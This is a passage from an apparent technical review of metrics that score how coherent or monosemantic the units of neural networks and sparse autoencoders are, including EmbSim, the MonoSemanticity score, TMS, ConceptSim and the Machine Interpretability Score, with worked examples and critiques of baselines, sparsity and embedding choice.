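The top pair is equally coherent in all three rows, but it gets the lowest value in the last row, where it wins by the widest margin. Raising its similarity to 0.60 in that row would lower the value further, to -13.

One pair can distort the average over 190. Suppose every top pair is at 0.30 and every random pair is at 0.10, except for one random pair at 0.001. EmbSim is then 3.56. If that one pair is at -0.001 instead, EmbSim is 0.41. A larger sample doesn't reliably fix this problem, because it also brings in more random pairs close to zero.

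EmbSim's chance level is close to 0 only if random similarities vary little, so a unit with no coherence can have a positive EmbSim even if all similarities are well above zero. Suppose that random pairs have a similarity of 0.2 half the time and 0.4 half the time, and that top pairs have the same distribution. When the two similarities are equal, the term is 0. When the top pair is at 0.4 and the random pair at 0.2, the term is 1, but in the reverse case it is only -0.5. The average over the four equally likely combinations is 0.125, slightly more than CLIP's published EmbSim of 0.11 on images. CLIP's WinRate on images suggests that its top images are somewhat more alike than random ones, but its EmbSim alone would not be enough to show this.

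The simplest remedy is to average before dividing:

$$\frac{\bar S_+ - \bar S_-}{\bar S_-},$$

where $\bar S_+$ and $\bar S_-$ are the average similarities of the top pairs and the random pairs. In the example with one pair near zero, this gives 2.02 whether that pair is at 0.001 or at -0.001. It also gives exactly 0 when the two averages are equal. It still fails if the random pairs average about zero, as they may for unrelated sentences. The plain difference $\bar S_+ - \bar S_-$ has no such weakness, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the random similarities makes it easier to compare across embedding models.

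### Choosing the baseline

What a high score means also depends on the baseline. Suppose a unit's top images show dogs of many breeds, with pairwise similarities around 0.5. Random pairs from a varied dataset have similarities around 0.2, so the unit's WinRate is close to 1, which supports the claim that the top images have something in common. If the baseline is random pairs of dog pictures, which also have similarities around 0.5, the WinRate drops to chance and gives no evidence that the top images share anything more specific than "dog". A unit for a single breed would score well against both baselines.

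Researchers can make this choice unintentionally through their dataset. If all the images show patches of skin, even a uniform random sample comes from one narrow category, and a unit's top-activating images must share a much more specific concept to beat that sample.

A baseline can also use inputs that strongly activate other units. If each input comes from a different unit's top set, the comparison controls for inputs that activate many units at once, such as unusually vivid pictures. If both inputs in each baseline pair come from the same unit's top set, the comparison shows whether a unit is more coherent than others in its layer. This comparison would have been useful for BERT, where the top sentences of random directions had recognisable patterns about as often as those of neurons. Neurons and random directions would both beat random sentences, but neurons would not clearly beat random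 directions.

Some tests leave inputs that activate the unit out of the baseline, so the choice of cutoff matters. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* takes its comparison images from the bottom half of a neuron's activations. In one of Bağcı and colleagues' tests on a small language model, the cutoff changed which method scored best. In that test, an AI judge describes a unit and then predicts which new examples activate it. When an example counted as active above 1% of the unit's maximum, some SAEs beat the team's own method, DUNE, which splits each neuron into parts that add up to the original. At a cutoff of 25%, DUNE beat every other method in the comparison.

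The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that a unit detects a particular breed of dog, a researcher needs other dogs in the baseline. Also reporting the score against random images would show how much of the similarity comes from the broad category of dogs.

### Near-duplicates

Twenty slightly different copies of one photograph would get a WinRate of 1 and probably a very high EmbSim, but they are hardly better evidence of what the unit responds to than a single image. If the photograph shows a red parrot on a branch, the unit might respond to parrots, red, branches or the photographer's watermark.

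Images from the web often include copies. To build a large image dataset, *MONET* (2026) first removed files with the same address and near-exact copies that differed only in compression or scaling. It found the near-exact copies by perceptual hashing, which is unreliable when an image has been flipped or cropped. It therefore also used an embedding model trained to detect copies, and kept one image from any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.75. This removed another 5.22 million images and left 111.5 million.

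The obvious remedy is to remove copies before choosing the top set, but it isn't always clear what counts as a copy. *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of memorization in image networks, gives photos of the same painting and consecutive video frames as unclear cases. For a coherence score, it makes sense to be strict and keep one frame per video, because the other frames add almost no variety. The threshold should apply to a copy detector, though, and not to the embedding model that computes the score. Otherwise it could remove different parrots for looking too much alike, when that likeness is what the score is meant to measure.

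### Broad and abstract concepts

A unit can also score low even if it responds to only one concept. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both dog ears and toy windmills. The dogs and windmills form separate clusters in CLIP's vectors, so this neuron would look polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues, who describe the neuron, consider this a disadvantage of using CLIP to evaluate neurons.

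Even an everyday concept can form more than one cluster. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) grouped people's drawings by their DINOv2 vectors and found pizza drawn both as a slice and as a wheel. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls a neuron "faceted" if its clusters share a meaning, as with a cutlery neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons. A neuron that responds to dice and poetry is polysemantic because the two have no shared meaning. The paper describes this distinction as subjective, since shared meaning has no formal definition.

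Similarity scores therefore favour narrow concepts over broad ones. In the SemanticLens study, one version of ResNet-50 had learned a mop-like texture that it used to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, corded coat. A more extensively trained version had a unit specifically for the Komondor. The Komondor unit's top images would presumably be more alike, but both units could be monosemantic. The more extensively trained version also had clearer units overall, and narrower concepts may account for part of that difference.

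One remedy is to compare inputs by what made the neuron respond. For each top image, Dreyer and colleagues calculated each previous-layer unit's contribution to the neuron's activation by multiplying the unit's activation by the neuron's sensitivity to it. Two images then count as similar if the same earlier units drove the response, even if one shows a dog and the other a windmill. This method can also distort the comparison. For some neurons, images from one ImageNet category, such as lacewings, formed a cluster only because their contributions were so similar.

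Measuring likeness with the network's own signals can also be circular. Bağcı and colleagues scored coherence with DINOv2's own vectors, and tested an alternative to DUNE that built its units from clusters of those same vectors. The alternative beat DUNE on this score, as they had expected, but did worse when AI judges compared the top images and when a single concept had to predict a unit's activations.

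A more direct check is to guess the shared property and make new inputs that vary it. For neuron 271, these could be plain triangles on blank backgrounds and pictures of floppy-eared dogs. If the neuron responds to the triangles but not to the dogs, the case for a single abstract concept is much stronger, even if the original images have low CLIP similarity.

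## Weighting similarity by activation: the MonoSemanticity score

WinRate and EmbSim need a fixed number of top inputs, and no single number suits every unit. The MonoSemanticity score (MS), from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, does not require one. It uses every pair of images in the dataset and weights each pair's similarity by how strongly both images activate the unit.

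### Calculating MS

For one unit and $N$ images, the calculation has four steps:

1. Rescale the unit's activations $a_n$ so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: $\tilde a_n = (a_n - \min a)/(\max a - \min a)$.
2. Multiply the rescaled activations of two images to get the weight of the pair, $\tilde a_n \tilde a_m$.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of the two images with an embedding model. The researchers mainly used DINOv2, which learned from images without captions.
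4. Take the weighted average over all pairs:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

Here is an invented example with two parrots, a ruler and a landscape, whose rescaled activations are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0:

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot and parrot | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.640 |
| First parrot and ruler | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
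| Second parrot and ruler | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| Three pairs with the landscape | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The weights add up to 1.16 and the products to 0.676, so MS is 0.58. The unweighted average similarity of the six pairs is 0.22.

The 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, form about 1.25 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a way to get exactly the same score without going through them one by one. If $\mathbf{h}_n$ is the embedding of image $n$, scaled to length 1, then

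$$\text{MS} = \frac{\big\|\sum_n \tilde a_n \mathbf{h}_n\big\|^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}{\big(\sum_n \tilde a_n\big)^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}.$$

Squaring a sum produces every pair twice, plus each image paired with itself, and the subtractions remove the self-pairs. For 65,536 images, this cut the computing time from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds. If many images activate the unit, the subtracted terms have little effect, and MS is roughly the squared length of the weighted average embedding. That length is close to 1 when the embeddings point the same way and much smaller when they point in different directions and largely cancel out.

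### An error in the preprint's formula

The formula above comes from the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The preprint divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of their weights. In the parrot example, this would give 0.676 / 6, or 0.11. Adding 96 images that don't activate the unit would lower the score to 0.676 / 4,950, or 0.0001, even though the unit hasn't changed. The NeurIPS formula would still give 0.58.

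The two formulas give very different scores for sparse latents. If a latent is fully active on 50 of 50,000 images and every pair among those 50 has a similarity of 0.8, its MS is 0.8 by the published formula and 0.0000008 by the preprint's.

Both versions report the same SAE scores, with a maximum of 1.00. Under the preprint's formula, a unit could reach 1.00 only if every image in the dataset activated it fully and all the images had the same embedding. The researchers therefore almost certainly used the weighted average from the start. The algorithm that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues attribute to the original study also divides by the sum of the weights. Anyone who implements the preprint's formula as printed will conclude that almost all SAE latents are incoherent.

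### Comparison with human judgment

To compare MS with human judgment, the team recruited 71 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each of 1,000 questions, three people saw the top 16 images of two units and chose which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing." The majority answer counted. The units came from CLIP, two SAEs trained on CLIP, and an SAE trained on SigLIP, another network that relates images to text.

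According to the proceedings version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, people chose the unit with the higher MS 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The preprint's main text reported 79.0% overall, with a range from 55.7% to 93.5%.

The overall figure gives equal weight to all differences between 0 and 0.9, but these differences aren't equally common among real latents. In one SAE in the study, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.19, so two latents picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2. For differences between 0.1 and 0.3, people agreed with MS only about two-thirds of the time. For differences below 0.1, the 126 questions don't clearly show that MS does better than chance.

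The study also can't show whether weighting by activation is an improvement. People saw only the top 16 images, so they couldn't judge the weaker activations that MS also includes. A plain average of similarity over the same 16 images might match their judgments just as well. The team released the answers, the images and the activations, so other researchers can test this.

### Results for SAEs

The team trained SAEs on several layers of a large CLIP model. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of neurons in the layer, and each image activates about 20 latents. The best results came from Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to reconstruct the layer's activations from the first few latents alone as well as from the full set. These are the scores for the last layer, which has 768 neurons:

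| Expansion factor | Highest MS | Average MS | Lowest MS | Active images per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | nearly all |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 650 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.23 | -0.03 | 320 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.22 | -0.05 | 160 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.19 | -0.07 | 82 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 | -0.12 | 23 |

The last column is an estimate for 50,000 images, based on the reported number of active latents per image.

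The paper's main results table contains only the highest scores, which make the widest SAE look best. But the widest SAE's average score is lower than that of the SAE with an expansion factor of 1. The paper reports that the average declines beyond a factor of 4, and adds that the absolute number of latents above any given score keeps growing. The highest score is weak evidence about the typical latent, because the widest SAE has 49,152 latents and therefore many more chances of producing one with an extreme score.

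The highest scores are just as misleading for comparing layers. With an expansion factor of 8, the best latent scores higher in layer 11 (1.00) than in the last layer (0.93), but the average score is lower in layer 11 (0.05 versus 0.22).

The comparison at an expansion factor of 1 is fairer because the SAE has as many latents as the layer has neurons. About 90% of the latents score higher than the original neurons. But this comparison has another problem, caused by how often the units are active.

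### How sparsity affects the score

CLIP's neurons can take positive or negative values on any image. After rescaling, only the image with the lowest activation has a weight of 0, and ordinary images fall somewhere in the middle. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on 20 pictures of parrots and 0.5 on the other 49,980 images. The parrots form 190 pairs with a weight of 1 each. The other images form about 1.25 billion pairs with a weight of 0.25 each, and about a million mixed pairs have a weight of 0.5 each. The parrot pairs contribute only 190 to a total weight of about 313 million, so their similarity barely affects MS. The neuron's score is close to the average similarity of the whole dataset, although its top 20 images would have a WinRate close to 1.

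The published scores fit this explanation. The 768 original neurons have an average MS of 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. The scores are probably this close because almost every image contributes to each neuron's score, not because the neurons are all equally incoherent. The low scores therefore don't show that each neuron's top images are unrelated.

If a latent is active on only two images, only one pair has a weight above 0, so the weight cancels out and MS is the similarity of those two images. If they are near-identical photographs, the latent scores about 1. If they are unrelated, it could score slightly below 0. In the widest SAE, the average latent is active on about 23 of the 50,000 images, and many must be active on far fewer. This would explain why the highest score rises and the lowest falls as the SAE gets wider. Reports of a score of 1.00 should include the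 number of active images, because the score may come from a single pair of duplicates.

But sparsity alone doesn't raise the average. Latents that were each active on 23 random images would still average about 0.0135. The SAE's average of 0.16 at an expansion factor of 1 is therefore evidence that the images that activate a latent tend to be alike. It doesn't show how much more coherent the latents are than the neurons, because MS averages similarity over only the active images for a latent but over almost the whole dataset for a neuron. A researcher could make the comparison fairer by keeping each neuron's strongest 2.6% of activations, the same share as for the average latent, and setting the rest to 0. An SAE with untrained weights would be another useful comparison.

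Making each image activate fewer latents also raises the average:

| Active latents per image | Average MS | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

(The paper's caption gives an expansion factor of 16 for these SAEs, but the row for 20 latents matches the results for a factor of 1.) With one active latent per image, the SAE in effect sorts the images into groups. The groups are fairly coherent, but they leave out more than two-thirds of the variation in CLIP's activations. A high average MS therefore doesn't show that the latents describe the layer well.

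The average latent in that SAE is active on about 59 images, more than in the widest SAE above, yet the average MS is 0.37, compared with 0.13 in the widest SAE. So rarity alone doesn't determine the average. Some of the decline in wide SAEs could come from latents active on fewer than two images. Such a latent's weights add up to 0, which leaves MS undefined, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' algorithm sets it to 0.

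#### Broad concepts and weak activations

Like other similarity scores, MS favours narrow concepts. A Matryoshka SAE trained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and other organisms, had groups of latents sized to match the levels of biological classification. Its first three latents had an average MS of 0.06, and its last and largest group averaged 0.24. The species in a latent's top images also tended to be more closely related in the later groups.

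Unlike a score based on the top 20 images, MS counts weak activations. But a pair of images that each activate a latent at 10% of its maximum gets only 1% of the weight of a pair at the maximum, so a latent can score fairly well even if its weak activations mix several concepts. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a latent that ranked 426th in its SAE by MS. Its strongest activations were on pictures of polar bears and ice, but its weaker ones included sports and food.

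Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues responded by adding a term to the training loss, equal to 1 minus the average MS in each batch of images. For one type of SAE trained on CLIP, this raised the average MS from 0.36 to 0.51 and hardly changed the variance explained. The same polar-bear latent then responded mostly to bears at all activation strengths. Because an SAE trained this way is optimised for MS, its score is no longer independent evidence of coherence. They therefore also measured class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. Class purity rose for every combination of network and SAE type, in one case from 0.152 to 0.723.

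### Dependence on the embedding model

MS has no baseline sample, so its value depends directly on how similar random images are under the embedding model. With a smaller CLIP model in place of DINOv2, the average MS rose from 0.01 to 0.48 for the original neurons and from 0.23 to 0.62 for the latents of the Matryoshka SAE with an expansion factor of 4. A score of 0.48 would be excellent with DINOv2, but any set of random images would get that score with CLIP.

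*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* reports that two images from a smaller set of ImageNet pictures had an average similarity of 0.07 with DINOv3, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.52 with CLIP.

Much of this difference disappears if the scores are rescaled so that the dataset's average similarity becomes 0 and identical images stay at 1. The original neurons' scores estimate that average because these neurons are active on nearly every image. The SAE's average score is then (0.23 - 0.01) / (1 - 0.01) = 0.22 with DINOv2 and (0.62 - 0.48) / (1 - 0.48) = 0.27 with CLIP.

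The two encoders also agreed with people about equally often in the user study, but at different score scales. People agreed with CLIP's scores 93% of the time when the scores differed by 0.2 to 0.3, while DINOv2's scores had to differ by 0.5 to 0.6 to reach that level of agreement. The choice of encoder therefore seems to affect the size of the scores more than the ranking of units, at least for the units in the study.

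A separate problem is that MS can be inflated when the embedding model resembles the network under study. An SAE latent is active when the network's vector for an image points far enough in a certain direction. If the same vectors are then used to measure similarity, the active images are alike partly by definition. For example, if many images each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with one direction, their average embedding has a length of at least 0.5, so MS can't be much lower than 0.25, whatever the images show.

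The main comparison in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* is circular because each network also serves as the embedding model for its own SAEs. Using a small CLIP model to judge a large one is less circular, but both learned from captions. If captions had taught both to treat wedding cakes and bridal dresses as similar, a latent for weddings would score well. DINOv2, which learned without captions, might give the same latent a low score. Both scores would be valid, since CLIP would be measuring a shared theme and DINOv2 a shared appearance. The results with DINOv2 are stronger evidence for the SAEs because DINOv2 learned similarity independently of CLIP.

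### Comparing images by their active latents

In July 2026, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* introduced the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which does not use an embedding model. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who proposed that the similarity of two things depends on the features they share and the features only one of them has. In TMS, an image's features are the latents it activates.

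A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average on the training data. This gives each image $n$ a set of active latents, $B_n$. The similarity of two images is the number of latents they share, divided by the number that are active on at least one of them:

$$J(n,m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}.$$

If one image activates latents for parrots, branches and leaves, and another activates latents for parrots, branches and sky, the images share two of the four latents, so $J = 0.5$. The TMS of a latent is the average of $J$ over pairs of images that activate it, using up to 1,000 randomly chosen pairs.

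The study tested TMS on 18 SAEs for each of three networks. The correlation between the TMS and MS of individual latents was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 DINOv3 SAEs, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. The paper attributes the weaker agreement to CLIP's narrow range of directions, which distorts MS. One DINOv3 latent, whose top images mixed animals, textures, boats and food, had a TMS of only 0.05 but an MS of about 0.3.

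But TMS also has a baseline, because two images that activate the same latent always share at least that one. If each image has 10 active latents and they share nothing else, $J$ is 1/19, or 0.053. With 64 active latents, it is 1/127, or 0.008. This difference is large compared with actual scores, such as the average of 0.084 that the paper reports for one SAE. It could account for part of the paper's finding that TMS is highest for SAEs with only 10 active latents per image.

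The score also depends on how consistent a latent's context is. A latent for birds' wings usually occurs together with latents for beaks and feathers, so it should score well. A latent for the colour red would be active on cars, apples and dresses, and could score poorly even if it responds only to red. A latent can also score too well, because if the same group of latents is active on both parrots and rulers, TMS will count all these images as similar. The paper suggests checking for such cases by measuring how much the network's own vectors vary within the active set, but this brings back some dependence on embeddings.

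To find out whether the scores predict anything about how the latents work, the study trained a simple classifier on each SAE's latents, removed the latents with the largest weights for a class, and measured the loss of accuracy on that class. It then correlated the loss with the average score across the 18 SAEs. When four latents were removed, the correlations were:

| Network | TMS | MS |
|---|---|---|
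| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

TMS did better for CLIP, as one would expect if CLIP's embeddings distort MS, but not for the other two. Sparsity may be a simpler explanation for the correlations, since SAEs with fewer active latents per image tended to have higher scores and to lose more accuracy when a few latents were removed. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents would show whether coherence matters beyond sparsity.

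### ConceptSim, a version for sentences

In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to sentences. They studied language models that sort texts by topic, sentiment or offensiveness. Their score, ConceptSim, is the average cosine similarity of all pairs of sentences that activate a unit. It uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the sentence encoder that Yan and colleagues used for captions.

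ConceptSim uses a cutoff instead of the activation weights that MS uses. It splits each unit's activations into a high and a low group, with as little variation within each group as possible, and counts only sentences in the high group as active. This removes small activations that may be noise, but a sentence just above the cutoff counts as much as the one with the highest activation.

Le Bail and colleagues take two further steps to address problems that also affect MS. To compare datasets, they subtract the average similarity of all sentence pairs in a dataset and divide by the standard deviation. A score of 0 means that the active sentences are no more alike than random ones. They also weight each unit by its number of active pairs when they average over units. Suppose one unit is active on two sentences with a similarity of 0.95, and another on 1,000 sentences with an average similarity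 of 0.10. A simple average gives 0.53, but the weighted average is 0.10, because the first unit contributes one pair and the second contributes 499,500. The weighting prevents a few rarely active units from inflating the result, but it lets the most active units dominate.

Le Bail and colleagues compared five ways of extracting units. ICA is a classical statistical method, ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept are earlier methods for explaining classifiers, and ClassifSAE is the team's own SAE, which learns to predict the model's decisions and penalises latents that are active on more than 10% of sentences. These are the results for the smallest and largest of the seven language models, averaged over four datasets:

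| Method | BERT: sentences active | BERT: ConceptSim | Llama: sentences active | Llama: ConceptSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 100% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.04 |
| HI-Concept | 39% | 0.18 | 61% | 0.10 |
| ConceptSHAP | 38% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.39 |
| Standard SAE | 20% | 0.31 | 42% | 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 10% | 0.45 | 10% | 0.37 |

ClassifSAE had the highest score for six of the seven models, with ConceptSHAP slightly ahead on Llama. The ICA units, which are active on every sentence, scored close to 0, just as CLIP's neurons get the dataset's average similarity under MS. The more selective methods mostly scored higher, and in a separate test, adding the penalty on frequent activation raised ConceptSim at every SAE size. So the table doesn't show whether ClassifSAE would still lead if all the methods produced equally selective units.

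Even the score of 0.45 reflects a modest difference. It means pairs of active sentences are on average 0.45 standard deviations more alike than random pairs. If both kinds of pair followed normal distributions with the same spread, the WinRate would be about 0.62.

The team also tested the reverse, whether sentences that activate the same units are similar, with a measure called SentenceSim. It counts how many of their five most strongly activated units two sentences share, and checks whether sentences that share more are closer in meaning according to the encoder. TMS relies on the assumption that images with the same active latents are alike, and SentenceSim tests that assumption for text. Sentences with the same top five units were more alike when the units came from ClassifSAE than when they came from the other methods.

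## Matching a held-out image to a unit's top images

Researchers can test whether a unit's top inputs help predict which new inputs activate it, instead of measuring how alike the top inputs are. If a unit's top images all show parrots and the unit detects parrots, a new image of a parrot should activate it more than an image of a car does.

### The task for people

Borowski and colleagues tested this prediction in 2021 with a two-alternative task, a common design in psychophysics, the study of perception. In the usual version, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The participant then looks at two new images, called queries, and picks the one that activates the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, which would be about 50% if participants guessed.

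The team used the task to compare two ways of showing people what a unit in InceptionV1 detects. Real images were more helpful than synthetic images generated to maximise the unit's activation.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, asked people to predict the effect of covering part of an image. The researchers made two copies of an image that strongly activates a unit. They covered the part that mattered most to the unit in one copy and the part that mattered least in the other, using single-colour squares of the same size. The 323 crowdworkers had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time with either real or synthetic reference images, and 60% of the time with no references, perhaps because they often guessed that the main object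 mattered most. The references therefore improved accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, although 67% is 17 points above chance.

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the original task again to compare nine vision models. They collected about 30 answers for each of 767 units, which cost at least $12,000, and found that larger models were not more interpretable. Later researchers could check automatic scores against their data.

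### Replacing the person with a similarity model

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* replaced the participant with LPIPS, a measure that compares images by their activations in a trained image network. For each query, the program finds the most similar of the unit's nine top images, then chooses the query with the closer match. It does not use the minimally activating images.

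In the early layers of ResNet-50, the program's choices predicted people's choices with an AUROC of up to 0.71. Agreement was lower in later layers, so the researchers used an early layer for the rest of their analysis of the network.

They decided against using the program's accuracy as a score, because it was often so close to 100% that it couldn't separate good units from very good ones. They used it to check their Interpretability Index instead, the average similarity of a unit's top five images. The index was higher for directions found by clustering the layer's activations than for single neurons. The team also added up the activations of pairs of neurons and calculated

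$$\text{Synergy}(a,b) = \text{II}(a+b) - \max[\text{II}(a), \text{II}(b)],$$

where II is the index. Most pairs had a negative synergy, so adding the second neuron made the top images less alike. But a good fraction had a positive one, as one would expect if some concepts are spread over several neurons.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which uses both sets of reference images and produces a probability instead of a right or wrong answer. It measures similarity with DreamSim, an embedding model that combines several vision networks and was further trained on people's judgments of which images look alike.

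For one unit, the calculation has five steps:

1. Find the 200 most activating and the 200 least activating images in ImageNet's training set. In each group, the 180 most extreme images become references and the other 20 become queries.
2. Form 20 tasks. Each has nine top references $E^+$, nine bottom references $E^-$, a query $q^+$ from the top group and a query $q^-$ from the bottom group.
3. For each query $q$, calculate its average cosine similarity $s(q,E)$ to each set of references. The difference $\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$ shows how much closer the query is to the top references.
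4. Turn the difference between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

5. Average $p$ over the 20 tasks.

The constant $\alpha$ determines how quickly the probability rises with the difference. The paper sets it to 0.16 to match the human scores on 5% of the 767 units. This value can't be right if the similarities are cosines, because the expression in square brackets is then at most 4 and $p$ is at most 0.65, while the paper reports scores as high as 0.99. Zimmermann and colleagues may have divided by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it, which would give probabilities in the reported range.

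Suppose the top query has a similarity of 0.6 to the top references and 0.3 to the bottom references, while the bottom query has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. The gap is 0.3 for the top query and -0.1 for the bottom query, so the difference between them is 0.4. Multiplying this difference by 0.16 gives a probability of 0.52, which is hardly better than guessing, while dividing it by 0.16 gives 0.92.

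### Agreement with people

Across the 767 units, MIS correlates at 0.80 with the share of people who answered correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that the random error in about 30 answers per unit limits the correlation to about 0.82, so there is little room for improvement on these data.

The choice of similarity model matters a lot for individual units. Replacing DreamSim with LPIPS lowers the correlation with the human results to about 0.5, and replacing it with DISTS, another older measure, lowers it to 0.70. But when the scores are averaged over each model's units, all three measures correlate with the human results at 0.98 or higher. As with topic models, a score can rank whole models well while making large errors on individual units or topics.

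The team also tested the score on units that nobody had judged. They chose the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to do the task. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between MIS and people's performance was 0.85. This is stronger evidence than the first result because the team made its predictions before collecting the answers, although choosing units from both extremes makes a high correlation easier to get.

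### Results for 835 models

A computer can score all the units of a typical model in less than an hour, so Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units from 835 image classifiers. They estimate that a human study of that size would cost more than a billion dollars.

The models' averages range from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. Most of the variation comes from the worst units. The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every model, but some models also have a large group of units that score only slightly above 0.5. More accurate classifiers tend to have lower averages, with a correlation between -0.5 and -0.6.

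The same pattern appeared while the team trained a ResNet-50. Its average MIS rose to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the training data, then fell as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a falling score may mean that the units' concepts are getting harder to recognise rather than that the units are becoming polysemantic.

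Within a network, average scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the layers, rise through most of the rest and drop again near the end. Wider layers also tend to score higher. Superposition could explain this, since a layer with more units can represent fewer concepts in each one, but wider layers differ in other ways too, such as depth.

SAEs changed MIS less than they change the MonoSemanticity score. In one GoogLeNet layer, the original units averaged 0.912 and the SAEs' latents averaged between about 0.90 and 0.92. In a ResNet-50 layer, the original units averaged 0.854 and the best SAE reached 0.922. The networks differ from those in the CLIP study, but the scores also use different sets of images. For a neuron, the MonoSemanticity score averages over almost the whole dataset, while MIS uses 200 images from each extreme of activation for both neurons and latents.

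### What the held-out image adds

A new image is a real test for a person, who has to form an idea of what the references share and apply it to an image that played no part in forming that idea. MIS has no such step. It only averages similarities, and the new image comes from almost the same part of the ranking as the references. Over 20 tasks, the similarity of the top queries to the top references is close to the average pairwise similarity within the top 200.

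The formula can be rewritten to show what else the score measures. If every image vector has length 1, and $\bar{\mathbf{e}}^+$ and $\bar{\mathbf{e}}^-$ are the average vectors of the two sets of references, then

$$\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-) = (\mathbf{q}^+ - \mathbf{q}^-)\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{e}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{e}}^-).$$

The score is high if the queries differ in the same direction as the two sets of references do. This requires the top and bottom images to differ from each other on average, but not that the top images share a single concept. Here are some invented cases, in which images of the same concept have a similarity of 0.8, all other pairs have a similarity of 0.2, and $p$ comes from dividing by 0.16:

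| Top images | Bottom images | Difference | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | Unrelated | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Two concepts, half each | Unrelated | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Four concepts, a quarter each | Unrelated | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Unrelated | One concept | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 0 | 0.50 |

A unit that responds to both parrots and rulers would score 0.87, which is within the range of the 835 models' averages. A person would probably get nearly every task right for this unit, because a new parrot obviously belongs with a set that is half parrots. The program that looks for the single closest match probably would too, which may be one reason its accuracy was so often near 100%.

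The fourth row is a bigger problem because the unit scores as high as a perfect parrot detector even though its top images have nothing in common. The score is high because the unit's bottom images are all alike.

MIS has one advantage over a score based on the top 20 images. If a unit's first 20 images are copies of one photograph and the next 180 are unrelated, WinRate would be 1, but MIS would be low. But 200 images are only about 0.016% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Matching accuracy fell when *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* took references and queries from closer to the middle of each unit's activation range. A high MIS therefore can't be taken as a measure of how well people could predict the unit's response to ordinary images.

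### Solving the task by elimination

People can also use the bottom (minimally activating) images to find the answer. In an example from *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, these images make it clear that the unit does not detect corn, so a participant can rule out the query that shows corn without knowing what the top images share.

To find out how much this helps, the researchers repeated the 2023 task but replaced the top images with uninformative ones from the middle of each unit's ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000. If people needed to understand the unit to do the task, they should have been right 50% of the time, the rate for guessing. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

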